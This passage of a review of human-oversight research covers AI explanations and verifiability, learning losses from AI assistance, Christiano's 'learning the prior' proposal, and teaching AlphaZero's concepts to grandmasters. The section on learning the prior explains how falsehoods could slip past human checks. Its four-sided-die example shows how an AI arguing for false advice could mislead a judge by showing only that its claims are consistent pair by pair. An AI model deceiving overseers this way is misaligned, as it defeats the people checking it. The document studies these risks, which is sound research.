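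In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with a language model's verdict, the model's stated certainty and two source documents that people could click to open and check the model's output against. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research. The confidence ratings from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* come from this experiment, which that thesis reprints.

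| | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the verdict when wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Gap (points) | 37.3 | 36.6 | 39.3 |
| Opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They also didn't detectably increase over-reliance, though the experiment could have missed an effect as small as the four points in the second column. They did reduce checking, since many people with an explanation left at least one document unopened. Some participants used the explanations and documents together: "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

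Warren and colleagues attribute the lack of over-reliance to the evidence participants had. This is plausible, but every group had the documents, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened without them. The decision was also easier to get right than a true-or-false verdict, since a cautious person could choose more research without saying that the AI was wrong. In a pilot version, participants had to decide whether the claim was true, and they often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers changed the question to draw attention back to the AI. People with good evidence and enough time may therefore have little use for the explanation.

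### Something to check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, account for such results by arguing that an explanation helps a person make a better decision only to the extent that it lets her verify the answer. They add that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. Suppose a model says that 8,051 is not a prime number. The explanation "because it equals 83 × 97" lets anyone who can multiply confirm the answer. "Because it lacks the typical features of a prime" might accurately describe how the model decided, but it doesn't help the reader check the answer. The model would also be right to say that 8,053 is prime, but no single multiplication can confirm that.

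The results of the experiment by Irons and colleagues fit the theory. For one-fact answers, such as a study's location, all three groups were about equally accurate. The explanation lowered accuracy on answers that summarised or combined information, such as a study's main finding. Readers can check those answers only against a larger part of the article, and the group with explanations did not have the article.

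A model's step-by-step reasoning gives readers a lot to check, but they still have to find the faulty step. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) notes that even accurate or faithful reasoning can make an error hard to identify. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who had tried to diagnose such reasoning complained that it was long and repetitive and jumped abruptly between steps. Several used web searches or their own knowledge to check a step, and one wanted a tool that would review each step and flag possible errors.

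People seem to make poor use of a system's track record, which a judge might fall back on when the content offers nothing to check. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a model that had been wrong in the last four trials persuaded people as often as one that had been right. When people were unsure of their own answer, an unhelpful model still persuaded them 61% of the time. Its success rate fell close to chance (21%) only when people were already very confident and had feedback that the model was consistently unhelpful.

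General warnings carry the opposite risk, at least when the judges are language models. *Beyond Belief* (2026) tested ways to make models less likely to accept misinformation. On Llama-3.1-8B, three of these methods made the model less likely to accept claims, whether true or false, raising c by about 0.3, but changed its AUC for separating true claims from false ones by less than 0.005. Results varied between models, and a plain warning did improve discrimination on one of them.

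Zhu and colleagues tested whether rewriting a justification without changing the answer could make errors easier to find. Numbered steps, formal wording and shorter text all lowered verifiability on school arithmetic and had small, mixed effects elsewhere. Adding doubt only to the answers in which the model was least confident worked no better than adding it to all of them, because the model's confidence was a poor guide to its errors. Steyvers and colleagues found that matching the wording to a model's confidence did help readers, but in their study the models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

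Two rewrites worked, and both added information. For mathematics, a model compared the answer with several alternative answers to the same question and pointed out where they disagreed. This raised v_bal by 0.024 to 0.083. It did not work reliably on factual questions, where a reader who sees two conflicting claims may have no way to tell which is true. For those, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each claim, and the rewrite added a note beside any claim the model judged false or could not verify. This raised v_bal by 0.026 to 0.086.

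A checker's note that a claim is false is useful if the checker is right, but a reader who acts on it has not verified the claim herself. She is now relying on the checker, a second model, and needs a way to tell when it is wrong.

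## What can people do once the AI is taken away?

In the tests of discrimination, people judged each answer with the explanation in front of them, so their scores don't show what they could do without one. Experimenters measure that by giving people an unassisted test after taking the AI system away.

Many tools don't need to pass such a test. As Trattner points out, a calculator can be valuable without teaching arithmetic. But an overseer has to check the same system that is helping her. If she can judge its answers only with its help, she will have trouble noticing when the help is wrong.

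### Performance and learning

Researchers who study learning use "performance" for how well someone does during practice and "learning" for the change that lasts afterwards. A student who copies ten correct answers from a chatbot performs perfectly and may learn nothing. People who have to struggle to recall a fact or find their own mistake often do worse during practice than people who get help, but know more later. Psychologists call such obstacles desirable difficulties. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that an assistant that removes them by default would also remove opportunities to learn.

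A convincing test of learning needs new items, no assistance, and a delay. A test right after practice may reflect ideas that people will forget within days, or irritation at losing the AI that will pass within the hour. Trattner suggests waiting a week or two, and adding later tests for tools that people will use repeatedly at work or in school.

The items' distance from the practice items also matters. Trattner grades this distance following Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci (2002). Suppose people have practised checking claims about vitamins by finding the original medical study. A claim about another vitamin tests near transfer, because the subject and the kind of evidence are the same. A health claim that rests on a doctored photograph is an intermediate case, with the same subject but different evidence. A claim about an election poll, which people can check by finding the original poll,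 tests far transfer, because they have to use the same strategy on a different subject. The overseer of a general-purpose AI system would need far transfer, since she can't practise on every subject the system might discuss.

### Two quantities to measure

Trattner separates the lasting effect of having practised with an AI system from the immediate effect of having it to hand. The epistemic transfer effect (ETE) is the difference in later, unassisted accuracy between people who practised in one way, *c*, and people who practised in another, *k*:

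ETE(c, k) = average of [Y_delay(c) − Y_delay(k)]

The tool-removal cost (TRC) is the difference the tool makes to accuracy immediately after practice:

TRC(c) = average of [Y_probe(c, with tool) − Y_probe(c, without tool)]

Y is 1 when a person judges a new claim correctly and 0 otherwise, and the averages are over people and claims. People must have access to the same other resources, such as web search, in both terms of a formula. Nobody can practise in two ways at once, so researchers estimate the ETE by randomly assigning people to a way of practising. To estimate the TRC, they randomly decide who has the tool on which claims.

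The table shows the four practice conditions in the protocol, with invented results for a test a week later.

| Practice condition | What people do | Later accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-first AI | See the AI's verdict and explanation, then judge the claim | 64% |
| Evidence-first AI | See the evidence and judge the claim, then see the same verdict and explanation | 68% |
| Active practice | Check similar claims without AI | 70% |
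| No additional practice | Spend the same time on something unrelated | 60% |

In this example, the answer-first group scores 4 points higher than the group with no practice and 6 points lower than the active-practice group. If the experiment is large enough to rule out chance, these differences show that practising with the AI taught people something that an unrelated activity did not, but that they would have learned more by checking claims themselves. They do not show that the AI made anyone less accurate than before. To establish that, researchers would have to measure people's accuracy before and after practice on equally difficult claims.

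Suppose also that, just after practice, the answer-first group judges 86% of claims correctly with the AI and 63% without it, for a TRC of 23 points. Despite its name, the TRC does not measure lost skill or dependence, because a more accurate version of the tool would raise it even if the users had not changed.

When a tool gives people a clear advantage now, but those who practised with it later do no better than a comparison group, Trattner calls the result "verification on loan" relative to that group. To establish this, researchers have to decide beforehand the largest difference they would ignore and then collect enough data to rule out a larger one, because failing to find a significant difference is not enough.

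This protocol is a proposal, and its accompanying data show how easily a study can fall short. In one experiment, 552 American adults practised checking health claims, some of them with an AI system. The answer-first group was right on 88.6% of claims with the AI and 69.2% without it. Tiredness or practice could account for part of this apparent TRC of 19 points, because everyone judged the four assisted claims first and the four unassisted ones last. About eight days later, 474 people returned to judge 16 new claims. The test found no advantage for people who had seen the evidence first, and if anything the estimate favoured the answer-first group. Because every group had practised, the experiment could not show whether anyone had learned anything.

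### Trials in which scores fell

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a widely cited trial with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took a closed-book exam. The researchers assigned whole classrooms to one of three conditions for the practice. One group had only their notes and textbook. A second also had GPT Base, a chat interface to GPT-4 much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was given the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints rather than answers.

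| Estimated score | Notes and textbook | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with help | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Exam, without help | 32% | 27% | 32% |

Students with GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice than students without AI, but 17% lower on the exam. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores almost unchanged. Its scaffolding thus removed nearly all of the harm, but its students learned no more than the control group despite their much higher practice scores. The margin of error rules out an average exam gain of much more than two percentage points.

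When Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base for the answer to each practice problem, it was right only 51% of the time, but these mistakes don't seem to explain students' exam results. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, so the researchers could check whether students did worse on the exam where GPT Base had made mistakes in practice. Its errors of logic, which were much more common than its errors of arithmetic, lowered practice scores sharply but had no detectable effect on exam scores. The researchers concluded that students had mainly used the system as a "crutch", asking for solutions without working through them.

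The exam came at the end of the same session, so it tested near transfer with no delay. Students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop after only 10 to 15 minutes of AI use. The researchers recruited 1,222 American adults for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. About half could consult GPT-5 while they worked through a series of problems. The researchers then removed it without warning, and everyone had three more problems to work on alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

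| Last three problems | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Solved, after using AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved, never had AI | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Skipped, after using AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped, never had AI | 11% | 7% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass by copying its answers. They dropped 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which left the weakest participants mostly in the AI group. In the second experiment, they screened people with a short test before anyone had AI, and the gap shrank to 6 points. In that experiment, the difference in how often the groups skipped problems could have been due to chance.

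These participants already knew how to add fractions, and fifteen minutes with GPT-5 is unlikely to have made them forget. They may have missed some useful practice, or lost patience once every problem took effort again. A test the next day might have distinguished these explanations, but Liu and colleagues did not run one.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) gave 52 programmers who regularly used Python up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

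The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points (the paper gives 17%). It did not finish significantly faster, because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant. The score gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them unaided, which probably taught them how. Losing this skill is worrying for oversight, because people reviewing AI-written code have to find its errors.

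### A trial in which scores rose

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got the opposite result. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half could use ChatGPT or any other AI system, and the others could use only ordinary web sources. All of them then took a short test without help. About a week later, they took a longer test and wrote a second essay, both unannounced and again without help.

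| | Without AI access | Effect of AI access |
|---|---|---|
| Test on the day | 56.3% correct | +7.2 points |
| Test a week later | 50.0% correct | +3.9 points |
| Self-assessed knowledge on the day (0 to 10) | 4.8 | −0.1 |
| Self-assessed knowledge a week later (0 to 10) | 3.8 | +0.2 |

The gain on the day is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). The smaller gain a week later is less certain (p = 0.068), but graders who did not know which students had used AI also rated those students' second essays about a quarter of a standard deviation higher (p = 0.083).

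Neither effect on self-assessed knowledge was distinguishable from zero, so a researcher relying on self-ratings would have missed the gain. In the Turkish study, the same researcher would have missed a loss. Shen and Tamkin's programmers judged their own learning more accurately, because those without AI reported learning more and did learn more.

Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other studies of AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29), so the falls in the other trials are not the general rule either. But many experiments in this field test specially designed tutors, so the average may be a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary chatbot. Few experiments test people after a long delay. Fan describes one, by Barcaui, in which people who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise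 test 45 days later than people who had studied traditionally.

### Scores with help are a poor forecast

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) show in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* why people's performance with an AI is a misleading guide to whom an organisation can trust to work alone. They had 124 people solve puzzles in which five rules determine the order of six objects. Nobody had help in the first and last phases. In the middle phase, some could give up a fraction of a point to have a simulated AI reveal the position of one object, which it always did correctly and without explanation.

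Wu and colleagues scored people by how many objects they placed correctly per minute, and used each person's score in the middle phase to predict their score in the last. The predictions were too high by 0.22 objects a minute for people who had asked the AI for help, and too low by 0.15 for people who had not. Some error in both directions is inevitable when one formula has to fit everybody, so the important figure is the gap between the two groups. If two people did equally well in the middle phase, the one who had used AI would later place roughly 0.37 fewer objects correctly per minute, about a tenth of the average score.

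Part of the reason is that the middle score counts objects that the AI placed. People who asked for help may also have been weaker to begin with or slower to learn. Whatever the cause, forecasters who rank people by their assisted scores will overrate those who rely on the AI.

The randomised comparison gives weaker evidence that cheap help slowed learning. People who could buy help at the lower price improved by 1.32 objects a minute between the first and last phases, compared with 1.95 for people who had no AI. This difference could easily be due to chance. People offered the lower price ended up as accurate as the others but took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than those who had worked without AI.

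### Who does the thinking

People may learn when they use AI to support their own thinking but learn little when it does the thinking for them, which would explain both the losses and the gains. Several trials fit this explanation when we look at how participants used the system.

Contractor and Reyes read their students' ChatGPT conversations. Most users had asked for explanations and written their own essays, and those students kept most of their advantage on the test a week later. About 9% of users, probably six people, had only used the AI to do the work for them. Their first essays were rated 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but their second essays, written without it, were no better than anyone else's.

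In the second fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. Shen and Tamkin used recordings to sort their participants into six patterns of use. Programmers who handed the coding to the AI, or repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code, averaged below 40% on the quiz. Those who asked about concepts, or for explanations of the code the AI had written, averaged 65% or more. But each pattern is based on between two and seven people.

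In the puzzle study, Wu and colleagues measured the share of time each person spent working before first asking for help. People with a larger share gained more skill, although the estimate only just excludes zero. The number of times they asked for help made no detectable difference.

In all of these comparisons, however, participants chose how to use the AI, and the experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that this matters. Participants who had access to GPT-5 but said they never used it later solved 89% of the problems, while the control group, which had no AI, solved 77%. Both groups had practiced without AI help, so the thinking they did during practice can't easily explain the gap. A more likely explanation is that people who decline AI help are more able or more determined than average. The short test at the start had shown no difference between the groups, so similar starting scores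 don't rule out this problem.

Experiments avoid this problem if they randomly vary how the AI helps. Contractor and Reyes count six such experiments, including the comparison of GPT Base with GPT Tutor and some that gave learners written guidance or required them to take notes. Steering people towards doing more of the work raised their later test scores in four of the six and made no detectable difference in the other two.

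Even this evidence is indirect, as Fan explains, because researchers can assign students an interface but can't control how they think while using it. A student can click through hints without considering them, and another can get a full solution and check every line. GPT Tutor also had the right answers, while GPT Base did not. More effort is not always better. In a semester-long trial that Fan describes, students who received only prompts to reflect on their work were less likely to revise it than students whom the AI told what to change. Fan concludes that the explanation is consistent with the evidence but not established.

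The trials also differ in what they taught, which could explain some of the disagreement. Facts about carbon capture are easier to pass on in words than the ability to debug a program. An AI system may therefore raise scores on a knowledge test by supplying information quickly, but lower scores on a skill test by supplying solutions. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because Shen and Tamkin's quiz also included questions about concepts, and the programmers with AI did worse overall. A trial that taught both kinds of material to the same people, with the same assistant, could test the idea.

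Most of these trials compared having an AI system with not having one, so they provide little evidence about explanations in particular. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) tested explanations more directly. It randomly assigned 274 people learning algebra or statistics to get hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help. People given ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those given no help, and their gains did not differ significantly from those of people given the tutors' hints. Human tutors could supply this help too, but they could not supply the ideas that the program AlphaZero found by itself and chess grandmasters then studied.

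The form of an explanation can also matter. Trattner cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on choosing exercises. People made better decisions on their own after explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with another option than after explanations of the AI's choice alone.

### Cheating, drop-out and tests that teach

A test of unassisted ability works only if people don't use AI. In the first pilot for the programming study, 35% of the participants who were not supposed to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin switched to another recruitment platform and checked recordings of participants' screens. Cheating by the comparison group during practice makes the two groups more alike, so the experiment underestimates the effect of AI. If people cheat on the final test, it measures the AI's ability instead of theirs.

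Even in-person supervision does not prevent all rule-breaking. At Middlebury, students who had been allowed AI during the learning phase were more likely to break the rules on the test that followed. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for about a fifth of the 7.2-point gain. They recorded no rule-breaking a week later, so the later result is less likely to be inflated, though it is also less precise.

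Data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, suggest how large the distortion can be. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning from word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. On supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems (margin of error 2% to 44%). On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. The unsupervised scores alone would have suggested that students were learning much more. This was not a randomised experiment and the researchers could not see who used AI, but it is hard to think of another reason why results on the two kinds of test would change in opposite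 directions.

A delay gives people time to drop out. If those who learned least from the AI are the least likely to come back, the scores of those who return will overstate how much it taught. This can happen even when return rates are equal, because different kinds of people may have left each group. Trattner recommends reporting results for everyone originally assigned, with explicit assumptions about the missing scores, and checking how much the conclusions change under other assumptions. The best protection is to lose few people. Contractor and Reyes paid students $5 for attending only the first session and $50 for attending both, and 97% returned, compared with 86% in Trattner's example.

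Finally, people learn from being tested, because trying to recall something strengthens the memory of it. Quiz questions can also reveal each other's answers. In another of Shen and Tamkin's pilots, participants scrolled between questions and used the code in one to answer another, so the researchers split the quiz into separate pages. A test before practice gives people extra practice, as does an intermediate test of how they do with and without the tool. The intermediate test may also give the AI group more of the AI's advice. Trattner's solution is to randomly excuse some people in every practice condition from the intermediate test, so that researchers can see whether taking it changes the later result.

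## Can people be taught what only the machine knows?

In most of those trials, the AI system taught algebra, programming or facts about blockchain, which people could have taught each other. An overseer may have to learn things that no person knows. Suppose a model recommends a treatment based on patterns it found in millions of medical records. A doctor who has never learned those patterns can check whether the recommendation fits what she already knows, but she can't judge the part that is new.

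*Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) proposed a way to give people knowledge that only the model has and let them, rather than the model, decide what that knowledge implies for new cases. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, discussed the idea as "imitative generalisation" in an interview with Filan (2021).

### Searching for good advice

A neural network that has learned from known cases may extend what it learned to new ones in ways no person would. Suppose every husky in a set of labelled dog photographs is on snow, while some huskies in a new, unlabelled set are on grass. The rules "huskies are large, fluffy dogs that look like wolves" and "dogs on white ground are huskies" could fit the labelled photographs equally well. A network may learn the second rule, much as the husky model in Colin and colleagues' experiment relied on the background. A person would find that rule absurd,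 even if she had never heard of huskies, because she has a better prior, meaning a better sense of how plausible each explanation is before she sees the data.

If the labelled collection were small, she could study it, work out what a husky looks like and label the new photographs herself. Christiano's proposal is for collections too large for anyone to study. It replaces the studying with a search for a body of advice, z, which might be a few pages of background facts, rules of thumb and estimates. The search and its use have five steps:

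1. A program proposes a candidate z.
2. People judge how likely z is to be true before they see any data. This is prior(z).
3. People take z as given and look at known cases one at a time. For each case x, they say how probable each label is. P(y | x, z) is the probability they give to the correct label, y.
4. The program keeps the z with the highest score.
5. People use that z to label a random sample of the new cases, and a model that has learned to imitate them labels the rest.

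The score has two parts, one for plausibility and one for predictive success:

score(z) = log prior(z) + the sum of log P(y | x, z) over all the known cases

*Notes on Learning the Prior* explains that this formula comes from Bayes' rule. If the cases are independent, the probability of z given the data is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability z gives to each known label. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The highest-scoring z is therefore the advice a person would think most probable after studying the whole collection, although nobody has to look at more than one photograph at a time. The search would need far more judgements than people could make, so models trained to imitate people's answers would supply most of the judgements.

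Here is how two pieces of advice might compare, with invented numbers and natural logarithms.

| | "Looks like a wolf" | "Is on white ground" |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Log of the prior | −6.9 | −13.8 |
| Probability given to each correct label | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Score after 20 photographs | −9.0 | −14.8 |
| Score after 200 photographs | −28.0 | −24.1 |

After 20 photographs, the description of the dog is more probable because the rule about the ground is so implausible to begin with. After 200, the rule about the ground is more probable, because each photograph favours it slightly and the advantages add up; the switch happens at about 128. So a human prior decides between explanations that fit the data equally well, but it doesn't take much data to override that prior when one explanation fits slightly better, even for a bad reason.

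Better advice would be that huskies look like wolves and that the ones in these photographs happen to be on snow. A reader could use this to predict the labels at least as well as with the rule about the ground, and would know not to expect snow in photographs from elsewhere, but the program would have to find this advice.

### What the checks cover

The experimenters can hold out some of the labelled photographs and see whether people label them correctly using z. Success would show that z contains something useful about photographs of this kind.

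There are no correct labels for the new photographs, so the experimenters can check only whether the imitating model agrees with people who are using z. If they compare 1,000 randomly chosen photographs and find no disagreement, the true rate of disagreement is probably below 0.3%. A model that gave a disastrous answer once in a million cases would almost certainly pass this check. And if the advice is wrong about dogs on grass, the people and the model will agree on the wrong label.

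A falsehood can survive in z if it affects only the new cases. Suppose the advice includes this invented claim: "Grass irritates huskies' paws, so a wolf-like dog on grass is almost always a malamute." No labelled husky is on grass, so the labels don't contradict the claim, and only people's sense of its plausibility can lower the score. A perfectly consistent reasoner would lower the score for every added claim, because two claims can't be more probable together than either is alone. But real people may find the advice more convincing with the added detail, as Cruz and Lombrozo's participants found an empty explanation more satisfying with jargon in it. The program would then choose the version with the falsehood.

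The advice could also consist of instructions rather than knowledge. It might tell people to multiply the brightness of each pixel by a given number, add up the results and answer "husky" if the total is above 40. People who followed these instructions could label the photographs well without learning anything about dogs. At the extreme, they would be running the original network by hand and would reproduce its strange way of generalising. The predictive part of the score would not fall, since it measures only whether the labels are right. The prior is supposed to exclude such advice, but nobody can intuitively judge how plausible a set of a million numbers is.

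This extreme may be hard to avoid. To compete with the network, z has to contain everything useful the network learned. *Notes on Learning the Prior* reports that both Christiano and another alignment researcher, Geoffrey Irving, came to think z would have to look something like the network's own weights. One version of the proposal keeps this form of z and labels the network's parts in words, such as "detects dog ears". A person could then reject a network in which the snow detector sets off the husky detector without any input from the ear or tail detectors. But the labels have to be right, because a snow detector labelled "husky" would do just as well on the known photographs.

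Even if z is in plain English, people may not be able to judge it if it is long. A reader can answer one question from an encyclopaedia by reading only the relevant entry, but prior(z) is the probability that every statement in z is true. If z contained 1,000 independent statements and a person was 99% sure of each, the probability that all of them were true would be about 0.004%. In practice the statements would not be independent, so she would need to know how they affect one another, and she can think about only a few at a time.

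Checking a few claims at a time isn't enough, as *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows with a four-sided die. Take three claims about a single roll: it is 1 or 2, it is 1 or 3, and it is 1 or 4. Each claim has a probability of one half, any two are both true with a probability of one quarter, and all three are true with a probability of one quarter. Now change the last claim to "it is 2 or 3". The probabilities for single claims and for pairs stay the same, but the three can no longer all be true. An AI system arguing for a false z could therefore correctly show a judge that every pair of its claims is consistent, even when the claims can't all be true.

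According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Barnes said in the interview that the direction seemed right but that nobody had a version of the scheme that seemed likely to work. Barnes has also compared the scheme with microscope AI, in which researchers train a network, extract what it has learned and have people use that knowledge without ever running the network on the task. Both ideas depend on people being able to learn what the network knows, and chess researchers have tested a small part of that assumption.

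### Finding new ideas in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, became stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself, without seeing human games. It rediscovered much of what people know about the game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) found that they could predict the presence of many human chess concepts from the activity inside its network.

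Other evidence suggests that strong play also depends on something besides human concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different grandmaster-level network. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play.

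In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher on the Elo scale, enough to score about 61% against the other, so these positions were likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late.

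In each position, AlphaZero examines many possible sequences of moves before choosing one. The researchers recorded the network's internal activity along the sequence it chose and along sequences it considered worse. They then looked for a concept vector, a list of weights v that gives a higher total for the chosen sequence at every step:

find the v with the smallest sum of absolute weights such that v · a⁺ₜ ≥ v · a⁻ₜ at every step t

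Here a⁺ₜ and a⁻ₜ are the activity at step t of the chosen sequence and of a worse one, respectively. The weights can't all be zero, but keeping the sum small sets most of them to zero, which removes activity unrelated to the choice. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality. As puzzles for each concept, they used other positions where the same vector separated the chosen sequence from a worse one.

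Most vectors found this way are useless for teaching, because they describe something familiar or apply to a single position. The researchers used two filters, one of which tested whether a concept could be taught. The student was an early version of AlphaZero, which had to agree with the finished program on fewer than 20% of a concept's puzzles so that it had something to learn. The researchers trained it on some of the puzzles and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

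To test whether concepts were novel, the researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network. In one late layer, the activity from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and the activity from human games in 7,857. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from the directions in AlphaZero's games, which removed another 27.1% of the remaining concepts. "Novel" here means that human games express the concept less well, so a grandmaster might still know the idea but rarely have a reason to use it.

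### Teaching four grandmasters

The four participants were all current or former world champions. In the first phase, they received four puzzles for each of three or four concepts and chose a move for each puzzle. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated. In the third, they solved four new puzzles per concept without help. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases and never told participants which puzzles shared a concept.

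Schut and colleagues taught with sets of puzzles and no explanation in words. They wanted to avoid the ways a written explanation can go wrong, and strong players are used to learning ideas from puzzles.

The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023), reported the scores as percentages. Each concept had four puzzles, so those percentages correspond to the counts below.

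| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | +6 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) | +21 |

The published paper gives the same counts, except that it lists the fourth grandmaster as solving 7 of 15 puzzles after teaching. The 15 is probably a misprint for 16, since the paper reports an improvement of 6 points, which fits 7 of 16.

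All four grandmasters improved, but together they solved only 11 more puzzles, and the fourth accounted for just one of those. If the teaching had no effect and each grandmaster was equally likely to do better or worse, all four would still improve one time in 16.

Schut and colleagues also analysed the 13 concepts separately. Scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. They give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because the smallest value that fits their description of the changes is about 0.32. With a standard error of 0.32, the gain would still be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.02), but the evidence for it would be much weaker than the published figure implies.

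Random allocation means the puzzles in the third phase were not systematically easier than those in the first. But with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one or two easy ones could account for the whole gain on a concept. A larger study could give half the participants one set first and half the other, so that any difference in difficulty would cancel out. In this study each grandmaster had different concepts, because the researchers preferred to test more concepts in the grandmasters' limited time.

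### A concept or a style

The study also had no comparison group, so the scores don't show what the grandmasters learned. They had just studied 12 or 16 puzzles in which the natural move was often wrong. A grandmaster who concluded only that AlphaZero tends to play quiet, surprising moves might do better on the next set without having learned any particular concept.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but reply that world-class players already look for unobvious ideas whenever they analyse a position, so a reminder to do so should affect them less than it would affect weaker players. That is reasonable, but the grandmasters had solved only a quarter of the puzzles in the first phase. Despite their usual habits, a hint about what kind of answer to look for could still have helped them a lot.

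The researchers did run the missing comparison on their student program, training some copies on a concept's puzzles and others on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The copies trained on the concept learned its new puzzles faster than the others, but they also improved more on the random positions. So the concept puzzles taught the program something about playing like AlphaZero in general, and they may have done the same for the grandmasters.

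Running the same comparison with people would help. If grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions for the same amount of time improved just as much, the improvement could not be attributed to the selected concepts. Testing everyone on a second concept they had not studied would also help. A general change of style should raise scores on both concepts, while a grasp of the first should raise scores mainly on that one.

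A stricter test would use positions where the idea looks right but fails. In one of the study's puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, where it provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, and several moves later it lets White give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and come out ahead. If the pawn hasn't moved, the same sacrifice loses. A player who had only learned that AlphaZero makes bold sacrifices would give up the queen in both positions, while one who understood the idea would do so only if the pawn had advanced.

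This puzzle also raises the question of whether the grandmasters lacked concepts or calculation. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that provoking a weakness is a familiar idea. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a chess player's commentary on the study, argues that people often know an idea and see it in the position but reject it because they miss a critical move further on. AlphaZero calculates much better than any person. If this explanation is right, the first-phase scores partly reflect the grandmasters' weaker calculation, and some of the later improvement could come from calculating longer in lines they would normally dismiss. According to the preprint, the first and third phases lasted two hours each, which allowed about eight to ten minutes per puzzle.

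A puzzle counted as solved only when the grandmaster's move matched AlphaZero's. This is a good measure of learning from AlphaZero, but it gives no credit for a different move of equal strength, and a grandmaster could get credit for copying AlphaZero's preferences without playing better. Playing out the chosen moves against a strong program would show whether the teaching had also improved the grandmasters' chess.

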